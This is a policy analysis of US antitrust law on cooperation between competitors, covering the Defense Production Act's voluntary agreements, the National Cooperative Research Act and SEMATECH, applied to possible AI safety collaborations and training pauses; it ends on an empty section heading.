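Egypt took control of the Suez Canal in July 1956. Much of Western Europe's oil passed through the canal, and shipping it around Africa would take many more tankers. Within about two weeks, US officials approved a plan for a Middle East Emergency Committee, through which American oil companies could share tankers and rearrange their deliveries. Officials could move this quickly because the companies already had a voluntary agreement on foreign oil supplies, and only a new plan of action was needed.

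The Suez Canal closed in early November, after Israel, Britain and France attacked Egypt. The N.Z. Press Association's *U.S. To Help Europe Make Up Oil Loss* reported that month that fifteen companies were ready to pool their resources. Attorney General Herbert Brownell approved the arrangement reluctantly. He said it had features he "might well deem objectionable in other circumstances", but there were too few tankers to meet Europe's needs without it.

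President Eisenhower then kept the plan on hold until the end of November because he wanted Britain and France to withdraw from Egypt first. Time's *OIL* (1956) reported that France had only about two months' supply left. Companies in an AI agreement would face a similar risk, because a government that can decide when cooperation starts may use that power for purposes they do not share.

Once the plan was operating, the companies replaced most of the oil that Europe had lost. They sent oil from the Americas to Europe and used Middle Eastern oil to supply customers who were easier to reach from there. The committee could not order anyone to produce more, and Texas regulators were slow to raise their limits on how much oil each well could pump. The companies stopped their joint work in the spring of 1957, when the canal reopened.

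By then they faced complaints about prices at home. In January 1957, Humble Oil, a Texas subsidiary of Standard Oil of New Jersey, had raised the price it paid for crude oil by about 35 cents a barrel, or roughly 12%. Other companies soon followed. Two Senate committees held hearings on the oil lift and the price rises. The U.S. Senate's *Emergency Oil Lift Program and Related Oil Problems* (1957) collects documents on both.

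In 1958 a federal grand jury in Virginia indicted 29 oil companies under section 1 of the Sherman Act, accusing them of using the crisis to fix the prices of crude oil and gasoline. Time's *GOVERNMENT* called it the first large criminal price-fixing case against the industry in more than 20 years. The defendants included Socony-Mobil, the renamed Socony-Vacuum. The companies argued that their costs had risen and that each had followed the market on its own. In February 1960, after hearing the government's evidence at the trial in Tulsa, Oklahoma, the judge decided it amounted to no more than suspicion and acquitted all the companies.

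The acquittal did not depend on section 708, because the committee's plan covered moving oil to Europe and prosecutors were concerned with what Americans paid. Still, executives from rival companies had been meeting regularly while prices rose, and it took them three years to be acquitted. AI developers could face similar suspicions if they met to discuss safety and then all raised their subscription prices.

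The government was also suing five of the largest oil companies over an alleged international cartel. The historian Burton Kaufman found that Truman and Eisenhower had softened the litigation against the industry because they thought national security required it. A criminal investigation of the companies' joint production had turned into civil claims about marketing and prices, which ended in consent decrees. Opponents of an AI agreement could reasonably fear that officials who depend on a few companies may likewise hesitate to prosecute them.

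Since the 1970s, the Energy Policy and Conservation Act has given oil companies a separate antitrust defence for sharing supplies in an international shortage.

### Ships on standby

The Transportation Department runs two agreements with shipping companies, one for tankers and one for other cargo ships. Members of the Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement, the larger of the two, promise to make ships and related equipment available to the military in a war or other emergency. Their commitments increase in three stages, and in the third stage most companies must offer at least half of their enrolled capacity.

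In return, members get priority for the military's peacetime cargo, which gives them a commercial reason to join and to keep attending planning meetings between wars. The antitrust defence lets them discuss how they would combine ships and share space, a subject competitors would normally avoid. Officials renew the agreements every five years.

Transportation Department officials told GAO that the agreements were useful because they regularly brought shipping companies together with the military to plan for a full mobilisation. The government appears never to have activated the sealift agreement, so it is hard to say how well it would work under pressure. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, for example, the military could hire the ships it needed through ordinary contracts.

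The agreements are the best evidence that competitors can cooperate under section 708 for decades. But shipping companies are paid for the vessels they supply, so the agreements do not show whether members would keep a promise that meant giving up revenue, such as an AI developer's promise to pause training.

### The pandemic agreement

On 27 March 2020, President Trump gave the secretaries of health and homeland security his power to arrange voluntary agreements on the response to COVID-19. Hospitals were already short of masks and gowns. FEMA began work on an agreement in April but did not publish it until 17 August. It held the first meeting to carry out the agreement in October and issued its first plan of action in December, more than eight months after Trump's order.

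FEMA used the first plan to coordinate the manufacture, allocation and distribution of protective equipment. FEMA's *Pandemic Response Voluntary Agreement Under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2021) records four more plans that followed in May 2021, including one for test kits. Another, on transporting medical supplies, appeared in FEMA's *Plan of Action To Establish a National Strategy* (2022).

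Companies used the plans mainly to exchange information and discuss what the country needed. In the spring of 2022, FEMA was still scheduling a two-hour meeting every two weeks. By September 2021, GAO could give only one example of a result of the agreement, a plan that helped coordinate the distribution of protective equipment. Officials had achieved more by then with the Act's other powers. They had used priority orders to speed up the delivery of more than 800 million N95 respirators, and had helped manufacturers increase their capacity by over 50 million respirators a month.

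FEMA officials and industry representatives later told GAO that the agreement had come too late to make much difference and had duplicated other work. Medical distributors had been cooperating with the government since the spring, under Justice Department assurances that were faster to get but weaker. FEMA blamed some of the delay on the waiting periods in the Defense Production Act, and in November 2024 it asked Congress for more flexibility in emergencies.

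Large companies could join more easily because FEMA invited organisations with "significant national capability and capacity", which would exclude many small manufacturers. FEMA had a practical reason to start with companies that could supply the whole country, and it publicly encouraged more of them to take part, according to FreightWaves' *FEMA launches 5-year supply chain plan for pandemic preparedness*. An AI agreement limited to developers with national reach would be harder to defend, because smaller competitors might suspect that the largest developers were setting the terms.

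### The nuclear fuel consortium

In May 2025, President Trump ordered the Energy Department to seek voluntary agreements with American nuclear companies. The United States depends heavily on foreign enriched uranium, and the department wanted companies to plan investment across the whole supply chain, from mining to recycling. In August it announced a consortium and issued the necessary rules.

The Department of Energy held a public meeting on 23 October and published a draft agreement for a nuclear fuel consortium on 17 November. It allowed only a week for comments (Nuclear News, *DOE-NE opens comments on new fuel consortium agreements*, 2025). Under the draft, any domestic private company could take part. An assistant secretary would lead the consortium, and its steering committee would include the companies and officials from the Justice Department and the FTC. Members would keep their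 records and communications for five years, and the department would publish their names every year (Exchange Monitor, *Nuclear Energy Security Monitor Vol. 1 No. 7*).

In March 2026 the consortium's seven committees held about two dozen short online meetings. Most of the committees covered one stage of the supply chain, such as enrichment, so direct competitors were likely to be in the same meeting. The utilities that buy the fuel had their own committee. Without official supervision, both arrangements would worry an antitrust lawyer, since sellers might agree on capacity and buyers on what they would pay.

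The meetings were closed to the public to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information. The Department of Energy's *Notice of Closed Meetings to Implement Voluntary Agreements and Related Plans* (2026) appeared on 9 April, after all of them had taken place. The department also announced an open meeting that month, but outsiders had no chance to object to the closed ones in advance. A consortium member defending itself in court would want to be sure that the department's rules allowed such late notice.

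On 23 April, eleven months after the President's order, the Justice Department approved an updated agreement and its plans of action. The department said in its *Antitrust Division Approves Department of Energy Defense Production Act Consortium’s Updated Voluntary Agreement* that it would lead the monitoring of the consortium, with the FTC and the Energy Department. The American Nuclear Society's *DOE consortium begins new initiative aimed at growing fuel cycle* reports that the consortium has since started an initiative to expand the fuel industry. It is too early to say whether the agreement will increase supply, because new enrichment plants take years to build.

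### The munitions memorandum

President Trump's June 2026 finding, published in the Federal Register, let the War Department start work on voluntary agreements with munitions suppliers but did not approve any.

Michael Cadenazzi, the assistant secretary responsible for the defence industry, said he wanted suppliers to "communicate and work together, essentially collude", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential ‘collusion’ through Defense Production Act*. He was probably trying to explain the law in plain terms, but a plaintiff suing the companies could quote the remark to argue that the department wanted more cooperation than it needed. The companies' defence would depend on what officials approved and how the companies behaved.

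Cadenazzi gave solid rocket motors as an example. He said that 10 to 12 companies wanted to make them and that he would like to bring all the suppliers together to discuss how best to approach the market. They could also discuss material shortages or how to get new products certified faster.

Talks among companies about how to test a motor should raise few concerns. But if the companies discussed which of them should enter the market, some might agree to stay out, and the military could have fewer suppliers. An AI agreement would need the same care if developers moved from comparing safety tests to discussing who should build which models.

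The War Department does not appear to have published an agreement, a list of members or a notice of a meeting since June.

### Why the emergency agreements came late

Section 708 works faster when companies already have an agreement. Officials produced the Suez plan in about two weeks by building on an existing agreement, while FEMA had to set one up before it could write its first plan. The Energy Department faced no sudden emergency but took even longer.

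AI developers that waited for a serious incident would therefore probably get their agreement after the most urgent decisions had been made. If they already had an agreement on testing, officials could add a plan for the incident more quickly, but the emergency would still have to be defined so that the older agreement could cover it. The Suez companies benefited from an agreement that already covered foreign oil.

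The successful agreements also gave companies something they wanted. Weapons makers had contracts to fill, and shipping companies gained access to military cargo. Oil companies could sell more oil if they found enough tankers. During the pandemic, by contrast, many companies had already found other ways to cooperate by the time FEMA's agreement was ready.

A joint slowdown offers developers less direct benefit. Each might value the assurance that its rivals would stop too, but the company closest to releasing a better model would have the most to lose. A sponsor could offer government contracts or computing time to companies that joined, but critics could then reasonably question how voluntary the agreement was.

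### Whether any agreement reduced output

The credit programme is the only agreement on the public record that was clearly meant to reduce what its members supplied. The record of the 30 early Korean War agreements is incomplete, so one of them might have limited a civilian product. The later agreements were meant to increase supplies, or to get existing supplies to people who needed them more.

Some of those agreements still left certain customers with less. A tanker that the Suez committee sent to Europe could not carry oil elsewhere, and ships reserved for the military would not be available to exporters. In each case, though, the companies supplied something that another customer urgently needed. A pause in AI training might free computing power, but it would not free a scarce model for someone else.

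No agreement appears to have delayed a new technology, so approving a joint slowdown in AI would be a new use of section 708. The credit programme would be only a partial precedent. Novelty alone would not make the slowdown unlawful, since Congress did not limit the section to familiar uses. But the Justice Department would have little experience to draw on in deciding whether a less restrictive agreement could work.

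### Evidence of harm, and the untested defence

There is little evidence that approved agreements have harmed competition or small firms, but officials have seldom looked for it systematically. GAO's 2025 review covered how agencies had used the Act and what difficulties they had met, but did not measure the effect on prices or on companies outside the agreements. The 1958 indictment was the most serious accusation against companies that had worked together under section 708, and the government failed to prove it.

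No published court decision appears to have applied the section's antitrust defence since Congress created it in 1975. Toto and colleagues, antitrust lawyers, found little guidance even on the exception for companies that set out to violate the law. The lack of decisions may mean that the procedure prevents abuse or discourages plaintiffs. It may also be because there have been few agreements, and most of them concerned goods the government needed.

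Courts have broadly interpreted another of the Act's protections, which shields companies from damages when government orders delay work for other customers. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), an airline sued over the late delivery of its aircraft, and a federal appeals court held that the manufacturer could use this protection even where officials had only asked informally for military work to come first. An antitrust court would probably be less flexible with AI developers, because section 708 sets out the approvals they need.

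Toto and colleagues wanted the Justice Department to promise to support companies in any lawsuit over an approved agreement. They also wanted it to argue that the defence blocks claims under state consumer-protection laws, though whether it does is unsettled. AI developers could ask for the same promise before signing, but a judge would not have to accept the department's arguments, and a later administration might refuse to make them.

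## Registering joint research under the National Cooperative Research Act

The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 lets companies protect joint research more easily than Section 708 does, but less fully. Section 708 protects companies only when the government starts, approves and supervises their agreement. Under the 1984 act, two companies can reduce the damages they might owe by notifying the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing a contract. No official has to approve the project or attend its meetings. Congress later widened the act and renamed it the National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA).

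### Japan and the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation

In the early 1980s, many American politicians and executives thought that Japan was gaining in electronics partly because its companies did research together. In 1982 the Japanese government began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year programme in which rival computer makers would develop machines that could reason. *An Econometric Analysis of Trends in Research Joint Venture Activity* (Link, Paton and Siegel, 2001) quotes a 1983 House report warning that the US share of the world's new technology had fallen from about 75% to about 50% in a decade and might soon reach 30%. A second report, in 1984, argued that joint research could reduce duplication and make better use of scarce technical staff.

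American companies responded with the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC). William Norris, head of the computer maker Control Data, promoted the idea in 1982, and MCC opened in Austin, Texas, the next year. About a dozen computer and chip companies owned it and paid for its long-term research on subjects such as chip packaging, software and artificial intelligence. Each planned to use the results in its own competing products. IBM, the largest computer company, did not join.

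The members' lawyers could not be sure how a court would treat MCC. In December 1982 the Justice Department said that it did not intend to challenge the company's formation, but it reserved judgement on the research programmes. The statement also could not prevent private suits for treble damages. The department had explained in a 1980 guide that it seldom objected to joint research, but its 1969 case against the carmakers had been about joint research.

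Congress passed the 1984 Act mainly to reassure companies, since courts had not been striking down research ventures. MCC registered that December, and SEMATECH registered later. But legal protection did not make MCC a success. *R&D Collaboration on Trial* (1994), by David Gibson and Everett Rogers, describes how hard MCC's members found it to turn shared research into products. AI developers could have the same difficulty with shared safety research, because each would have to build the findings into its own models.

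### What registration does for a company

The *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* defines a joint venture broadly, as any group of activities that two or more parties undertake for purposes such as systematic study, testing engineering techniques, building prototypes, or collecting and exchanging research information. The parties do not have to set up a company.

Courts must judge a joint research venture under the rule of reason, whether the case is brought under federal antitrust law or a similar state law. They must consider competition in research as well as in finished products, and they may count worldwide capacity when defining the market. This could help American AI developers argue that a safety project involving three of them still leaves plenty of competition, including from China.

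This protection is automatic, according to the Department of Justice's *Filing a Notification Under the NCRPA*, but it covers only someone "making or performing a contract". Felstead sees a gap because the definition of a joint venture seems to include cooperation without a contract, which the protection does not cover.

Companies must file a notification to get the second benefit, which limits a successful plaintiff to its actual loss, plus interest and legal costs. The limit also applies to suits by state attorneys general and to damages under similar state laws. Interest normally runs from the date of the injury, so a company that loses a case years later may pay somewhat more than a third of a treble award. The Act does not change joint and several liability, so one participant could still owe the whole amount.

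The limit applies only if the plaintiff sues after the notification takes effect. The *Buist* plaintiffs have already sued, so AI developers could not reduce the damages in that case by registering now, even if the Act covered the alleged agreement. The Act's wording suggests that a notification can cover earlier conduct within its scope, as long as nobody has sued over that conduct yet.

The Act also lets a winning defendant in a case about a joint venture recover its legal fees if the claim was frivolous, unreasonable, without foundation or in bad faith. Winning defendants in ordinary antitrust cases cannot recover theirs. The rule applies whether or not the venture has registered. A defendant would not recover fees from a plaintiff whose case was weak but reasonable.

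### How to file

A research venture sends the Justice Department and the FTC a letter that names its members and describes the venture's nature and objectives. It also drafts its own notice for the *Federal Register*, which the Justice Department is supposed to publish within 30 days. The lower damages apply from publication, or from the end of the 30 days if the department misses the deadline.

The published notice need only describe the work in general terms, and the agencies must keep the rest of the filing confidential. This would suit AI developers that want to study dangerous capabilities without publicizing them. But the lower damages apply only to conduct "within the scope" of the notification, so if the filing is vague, a plaintiff can argue that it doesn't cover the conduct in question.

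A venture must report changes in its membership within 90 days and should file again if its objectives change. For example, a group formed to test whether models help with cyberattacks would need a new filing before it could safely rely on the Act's limit on damages for joint work on biological weapons risks.

The agencies do not judge whether a venture is lawful, and a company cannot use their silence as evidence that it is. The government can still sue a registered venture. If a court has already ordered the members to stop part of their venture and they continue that part, the limit on damages no longer applies to it.

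### Production ventures and standards bodies

The U.S. Congress's *National Cooperative Production Amendments of 1993* extended the Act to companies that make a product or provide a service together. Such a venture qualifies for the lower damages only if its main production facilities are in the United States and every party that controls a member is American or comes from a country whose antitrust law on joint production treats American companies equally.

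These conditions do not apply to pure research. AI developers that built a model together only to test safety techniques could probably register the project as work on an experimental prototype, whatever countries they came from. If they sold access to the model, they would be producing a service and would have to meet the conditions.

In 2004 Congress extended the Act to organisations that write voluntary technical standards. To qualify, an organisation must be open, balance the interests involved, follow due process, allow appeals and work by consensus. The Frontier Model Forum would probably not qualify in its present form, because its members are a few large companies.

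The 2004 protection covers the standards organisation, not the companies that take part in it. A developer that sends its engineers to write a standard still faces treble damages if the standard breaks antitrust law and the developer is likely to benefit directly from it.

Felstead suggests studying whether the outside auditor in Alaga and Schuett's pausing scheme could count as a standards body. The Act's text gives this idea some support, because standards work includes checking whether products conform to a standard, and Congress excluded limits on output only for joint ventures. An organisation might therefore keep its protection if it wrote a standard against releasing models that fail a certain test. But that protection would not cover developers who promised one another to obey the standard.

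### What the Act leaves out

Critics argue that joint ventures weaken the competition that innovation needs, as the Congressional Research Service's *Cooperative R&D* notes. Congress addressed this objection by excluding eight kinds of activity from the definition of a joint venture. The table lists the exclusions that matter most for AI developers.

| Excluded activity | Main exception | Consequence for AI developers |
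|---|---|---|
| Exchanging information about prices, costs, sales, marketing or distribution | The venture reasonably requires it | They can seldom discuss prices or release dates |
| Exchanging information about production outside the venture | The venture reasonably requires it | They can describe how they trained a model if the joint tests depend on it |
| Restricting what a member markets or provides | Distributing the venture's own products among its members, or licensing its inventions | A promise to delay a release has no protection |
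| Restricting a member's other research | The limit is reasonably required to prevent misuse of confidential information or the venture's results | A promise not to train larger models has no protection |
| Restricting a member's production outside the venture | None | A cap on the services that each developer supplies has no protection |

Most pooled safety work fits within these limits. Felstead thinks the Act would probably cover joint red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and the exchange of benchmarks for how well models resist such attempts. The developers could also exchange accident reports if they signed a contract to study the accidents, but they would need to leave out details the study doesn't require, such as which customers had complained.

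The exception for confidential information would be useful if developers tested each other's unreleased models. They could agree that engineers who had seen a rival's model would not work on a competing one for six months. The agreement would restrict the developers' other research, but its purpose would be to stop them from copying each other's work.

A joint slowdown cannot easily use the same exception, because its purpose is to prevent danger rather than copying. The Act also has a general exception for limits that a venture reasonably requires, but that exception is subject to the stricter rules on marketing, research and production. Developers that defended a pause as ancillary to joint safety testing would therefore have to rely on ordinary antitrust law, without the Act's guarantee of the rule of reason or its lower damages.

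Developers would have more freedom over a model they built together. They could decide to stop training it, because the Act lets a venture control its own work, but each member would have to remain free to train a rival model. If they agreed to give up their separate projects in favor of the joint one, they would lose the Act's protection for that agreement and create a much larger competition problem than a short pause would.

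### Who registers

The number of new ventures registered each year rose during the Act's first decade and then fell sharply. *Industrial technology alliances registered under National Cooperative Research and Production Act*, a table compiled for the National Science Foundation, lists 524 new ventures between 1994 and 2003. Registrations peaked at 115 in 1995 and fell to 22 in 2003. The decline began soon after Congress widened the Act, so broader protection was evidently not enough to keep companies filing.

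Link and colleagues used monthly filings from 1985 to 1998 to try to explain the decline. They found that companies filed less often when American firms did better in world high-technology markets, and the American share of those markets rose from 29.2% in 1994 to 37.5% in 1998. The government also cut the Advanced Technology Program, which helped pay for early-stage research, from $512 million in 1995 to $212 million in 1998. The pattern of filings had shifted when that programme began, which suggests that public money had encouraged companies to cooperate.

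They also found fewer filings when there were more mergers, perhaps because some companies bought their research partners instead. Contrary to their expectations, companies filed more when the economy was strong.

These results are suggestive, but many things changed over those 14 years, and their effects are hard to separate. Filings are also an imperfect measure of cooperation. Firms that see little risk of a lawsuit may not register their venture, and a registered venture may achieve nothing. The study therefore cannot show how many projects would have failed without the Act.

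The register is still in use. On one day in March 2026, the *Federal Register* carried notices from a consortium for making medicines, a foundation that supports the programming language Rust, and MLCommons, which develops benchmarks for AI systems. Like these, many registered groups now have open membership and member lists that change often.

MLCommons, which first registered in September 2020, is the clearest example of an AI body using the Act. The Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (2026) lists the members that had joined by January 2026, including companies in the United States and Taiwan and individuals in Beijing and Seoul. The department published this notice eight weeks after MLCommons filed it, so the group would have relied on the 30-day rule for protection in the meantime. The AI Infrastructure Alliance, another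 industry group, reported new members in December 2024, according to the department's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993*.

The Frontier Model Forum does not appear to have registered, although readers should search the *Federal Register* before relying on this. Its members announced their agreement to share information in March 2025, so the 90-day period to register that agreement has probably passed. A court might still have to apply the rule of reason to their work under the agreement, but without registration a successful plaintiff could claim treble damages. The members could sign and register a new agreement for a new project.

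### Lawsuits over joint work on safety

Courts have seldom had to decide what the Act protects, but two cases involved ventures much like the ones AI developers might form.

In 1988 several computer makers set up and registered the Open Software Foundation to develop a common operating system. When the foundation chose another company's security software for the system, a rejected supplier, Addamax, sued, accusing the members of using their combined buying power to force down the price of such software. In 1998 a federal appeals court ruled for the foundation because its conduct had not been a material cause of Addamax's losses. The court also thought judges should rarely apply the per se rule to a genuine joint venture. AI developers that chose a safeguard together could expect a similar complaint from the companies whose products they rejected.

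The other case concerned table saws. In 1999 Stephen Gass invented a saw that detects contact with skin and stops the blade almost immediately. He could not persuade the large toolmakers to license it, so he and his partners founded SawStop and sold their own saws. Five of the toolmakers, including Black & Decker, Bosch and Ryobi, formed a joint venture to develop a different system. Levin (2014) reports that the companies ended the venture in 2009 and said their design was better than SawStop's.

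The Power Tool Institute, the toolmakers' trade association, had registered a venture on table saw guards in November 2006 (Department of Justice, *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993*, 2006). It is unclear whether this was the same project.

SawStop sued in February 2014, alleging that about two dozen manufacturers had used the institute to agree not to license its technology (Mintz's *Buzzsaw or SawStop*, 2014). The toolmakers replied that the technology was commercially unproven and that SawStop wanted unreasonable royalties (Pro Remodeler's *SawStop Antitrust Lawsuit Gets Supreme Court Boost*). An appeals court let part of the case continue, but in October 2016 a judge dismissed the claims against Black & Decker, Bosch and Ryobi because SawStop had sued too late (Law360's *SD3, LLC et al v. Black & Decker (U.S.), Inc. et al*).

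The toolmakers' research may have been genuine, since Bosch later sold a saw that used technology from the institute and from Bosch's own engineers, according to Fine Homebuilding's *Bosch Responds to SawStop Lawsuit* (2016). No court decided whether the manufacturers had agreed to keep SawStop's invention out of their products, because the case ended on the ground that it was filed too late.

Registration would probably not have protected such an agreement. The Act does not protect limits on licensing inventions developed outside a venture, unless they are needed to protect confidential information. Each member of an AI safety project should therefore remain free to buy a better safeguard from someone else.

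### Is the Act useful to AI developers?

Supporters of AI cooperation disagree about whether the Act would help them much. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that AI research moves too fast for formal contracts, so developers generally won't be able to use the notification process. A researcher who finds a flaw in several companies' models needs to warn the other companies at once. The article's writers are not neutral, because they work through the Law Reform Institute, which drafted its own antitrust proposal and advised the sponsors of a bill now before Congress.

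Registration is too slow for improvised contacts between researchers whose companies have no agreement, but speed is less of a problem if the companies prepare. Developers could sign a general contract to study and exchange information about dangerous flaws, register it, and then let their researchers talk whenever they find a flaw. The Act does not require a new notification for each conversation.

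Even with preparation, a start-up that finds a flaw may not have joined the contract, and the developers' lawyers would still have to tell researchers what to leave out. The Frontier Model Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, has testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from discussing how to stop rivals from copying their models. Limiting liability to single damages might not have changed their minds, because a class of millions of subscribers could still claim a large sum, and the companies would have to hand over internal documents even if they eventually won.

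Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, proposes keeping the Act and widening it to let developers limit output when they can show that the limit is linked to reducing a risk. Only specific triggers, such as a newly discovered vulnerability or dangerous capability, could start the process, which would have to be transparent, temporary and open to review. He compares the developers' position with that of the Act's original supporters, who argued that the threat of litigation was holding back American technology.

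The National Cooperative Research Act is a better precedent for joint safety work by AI companies than for agreements to pause development. In 1984 Congress protected companies that wanted to do research together and left them free to compete in everything else. Opponents can fairly say that an exception for pauses would abandon the compromise that made the Act acceptable. Supporters can answer that the exception would be much narrower than a general right to restrict output.

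Congress would have to amend more than the rule on output, because a pause could also fall under the separate exclusions for marketing, production and other research. Even if Congress amended those as well, the developers would gain only review under the rule of reason and lower damages. They could still lose in court, because under *Professional Engineers* judges weigh benefits to competition, not public safety. An effective amendment would have to require judges to count a lower risk of disaster in the developers' favour.

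It would also have to specify who reviews the pause. If officials had to judge whether a model was dangerous and how long its developers should wait, they would need technical staff and powers the Act does not give them.

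## SEMATECH: how rivals shared research with public money

SEMATECH, short for Semiconductor Manufacturing Technology, is the best-known venture to register under the National Cooperative Research Act. In 1987, a group of competing American chipmakers agreed to fund joint research on manufacturing, and the Defense Department agreed to match their contributions. Between 1982 and 1987, the American share of the world semiconductor market had fallen from over 50% to about 38%, while Japan's had risen from 28% to 44%, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Sematech Expands its Role in Contamination Control*.

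### How the companies set it up

The 14 founding members were Advanced Micro Devices, AT&T, Digital Equipment, Harris, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel, LSI Logic, Micron Technology, Motorola, National Semiconductor, NCR, Rockwell and Texas Instruments. Together they had about 80% of American chipmaking capacity. A later head of SEMATECH recalled in MIT Technology Review's *Lessons from Sematech* (2011) that Charles Sporck, who ran National Semiconductor, spent so long lobbying for the project in Washington that he nearly let his own company fail.

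The companies' best argument was national security, because American weapons depended on advanced chips that the country might soon have to buy abroad. In December 1987 Congress authorised the Defense Department to pay up to half of SEMATECH's costs. The department planned to contribute $100 million a year for five years through DARPA, its advanced research agency. By the end of 1991 the member companies had contributed $393 million and DARPA $370 million.

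Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, describe most of the original rules, and GAO's reviews of SEMATECH supply the rest.

| Subject | Original rule |
|---|---|
| Dues | 1% of a member's chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million a year |
| Joining late | New members paid dues for every year since the start, so companies could not wait to see whether SEMATECH succeeded |
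| Voting | Each member had one vote on the board |
| Leaving | Members gave two years' notice |
| Members' own research | No limits |
| Products | SEMATECH could not sell chips |
| Research results | SEMATECH licensed them only to members for two years, then to other American companies for a small royalty |
| New equipment | Suppliers that SEMATECH had helped could sell the resulting machines only to members for one year |

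The dues favoured large companies. A company with $50 million in chip sales paid 2% of its sales, while one with $3 billion paid 0.5%. SEMATECH argued that the cap on dues protected small members, since no company could contribute enough to dominate the others.

Foreign companies could not join. SEMATECH turned away at least one Japanese applicant in 1988, though accounts differ on which. Irwin and Klenow name Hitachi's American subsidiary, while Flamm and Wang, in *SEMATECH Revisited*, name NEC.

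The member companies chose the research, and Congress limited the Defense Department's power to change it. DARPA officials attended board meetings but were not board members. DARPA still had influence because it controlled half the money. Before making its first payment in May 1988, it made SEMATECH promise to write a detailed operating plan and to spend at least 20% of its budget on outside research. About 140 companies that supplied chipmakers with equipment and materials formed their own group, which had one seat on the board.

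SEMATECH built its research factory in Austin, Texas. In 1991 it had 716 workers, of whom 219 were on loan from member companies, typically for two years. The workers on loan made up nearly 60% of the technical staff. At first many companies did not send their best people. William Spencer took over in 1990 after the death of SEMATECH's first head, the Intel co-founder Robert Noyce. Spencer asked for particular engineers and pressed their chief executives to release them. Strong engineers were also more likely to get their own companies to use the research when they returned.

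### Why SEMATECH turned to equipment

SEMATECH originally planned to spend more than 80% of its budget in-house. It would develop advanced manufacturing processes at the Austin factory, and members would then adopt them. Building the factory and its utility building, along with renovating an office, cost $177 million.

In early 1989 an internal SEMATECH study found that members expected to buy less than 40% of the equipment for their most advanced factories from American suppliers. GAO's *Federal Research* (1990) reports that four of the top five equipment suppliers were already Japanese. SEMATECH concluded that the American suppliers might not survive, and shifted much of its budget to helping them. Projects with equipment makers received about $130 million of its $233 million budget in 1991, up from less than $30 million two years earlier.

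The change was costly. By 1992, the Austin factory was running at only about 60% of capacity, and SEMATECH had surplus equipment that had cost $55 million. GAO thought a proper study of the suppliers at the start would have led to a cheaper factory.

Members also found it easier to share work on equipment than on their manufacturing processes. Grindley, Mowery and Silverman (1994), in *SEMATECH and collaborative research*, note that the original aim of developing next-generation manufacturing technology had proved hard to achieve. A chipmaker's process was one of its most valuable secrets, because it largely determined how many working chips the company got from each silicon wafer. Information about the machines was less sensitive. Members bought many of them from the same suppliers, and each had been spending money to test them. They could share the test results without revealing exactly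 how they used the machines.

Suppliers saved money too. Silicon Valley Group was trying to develop 28 subsystems at once for a single machine because each customer wanted something different. A SEMATECH team agreed on the ten most important, and making those the standard version cut development time by nine months. SEMATECH also wrote a common procedure for testing new machines and a model for comparing their full cost. At least eight members adopted the model.

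The largest equipment programme was in lithography, the process of transferring circuit patterns onto chips. SEMATECH spent $145 million on it between 1988 and 1992, mainly on machines from two American suppliers, Silicon Valley Group and GCA. Four members tested GCA's machines on their own production lines and sent SEMATECH the performance data. GAO's *Federal Research* (July 1992) credited both suppliers with closing the technical gap with Japan.

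GCA's parent company nevertheless closed it in 1993. SEMATECH could help GCA build a good machine, but members still decided for themselves what to buy. If they had agreed to buy from GCA instead of its Japanese competitors, they would have created a new antitrust problem.

### What members got for their money

SEMATECH's main technical goal was to show by the end of 1992 that it could make chips with features 0.35 microns wide, using only American equipment. A micron is a millionth of a metre, and the most advanced mass-produced chips in 1989 had features of about 0.8 microns. In July 1992, GAO found that SEMATECH was on schedule. But SEMATECH's original mission was to restore American leadership in manufacturing, and GAO expected the new equipment only to match Japan's.

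American factories were becoming more efficient. According to the market researcher VLSI Research, the share of chips that worked when tested on the wafer rose from 60% in 1986 to 84% in 1991. Japan's share rose from 75% to 93%, so the gap narrowed from 15 percentage points to 9.

GAO asked the members what return they had received. Six said they were at least breaking even, and two more said they had done so for the first time in 1991. NCR said it had introduced new technology 9 to 12 months sooner because of SEMATECH. Harris and LSI Logic were disappointed, and the others gave no overall answer. Most of these companies wanted federal funding to continue, so they had a reason to report good returns.

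Link, Teece and Finan (1996), in *Estimating the Benefits from Collaboration*, more systematically calculated members' rate of return on a sample of projects completed by April 1993. This can show whether individual projects paid off for members, but it does not measure benefits to other companies or changes in members' own research budgets. Silicon Semiconductor's *SEMATECH’s collaborative model* reports SEMATECH's later claim that members earned 540% a year on their investment. The claim came from a SEMATECH strategist promoting its approach to other industries, so it deserves little weight.

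Irwin and Klenow asked whether the government needed to pay for SEMATECH. If its members were funding research that would help the whole industry but that no company would pay for alone, their total research spending should have risen, and there was a case for a subsidy. If they were mainly avoiding duplicate work, their spending should have fallen, and they had good reason to cooperate without public money.

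A study of 71 American companies from 1970 to 1993 compared the share of sales that SEMATECH members and non-members spent on research. It adjusted for each company's usual spending, its age, its spending the year before and changes across the industry. SEMATECH appeared to reduce members' research spending by between 1.0 and 1.8 percentage points of sales. A reduction of 1.4 points amounted to about $300 million a year. The study presents this as evidence that members were avoiding duplicate research. It found no clear effect on investment or productivity.

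There are reasons to doubt this result. The data covered only six of the 14 members, and companies had chosen whether to join. Flamm and Wang also found errors in the published results, including an estimated reduction of about one percentage point that should have been almost zero. Twelve of the 71 companies in the data were not directly involved in making semiconductors. Flamm and Wang added 46 companies and extended the data to 1998, but their estimates were still very uncertain. They concluded only that SEMATECH seemed to have reduced members' research spending somewhat.

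They also rejected the argument that cost sharing is no reason for a subsidy. Two companies that share early research may start projects that would lose money for either one alone. Suppose each company needs $30 million of preliminary research before a $20 million project of its own, which would bring in $45 million. Neither would spend $50 million to earn $45 million. If they split the preliminary research, each spends $35 million and makes a $10 million profit, so sharing leads to more research.

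### Did SEMATECH cause the American recovery?

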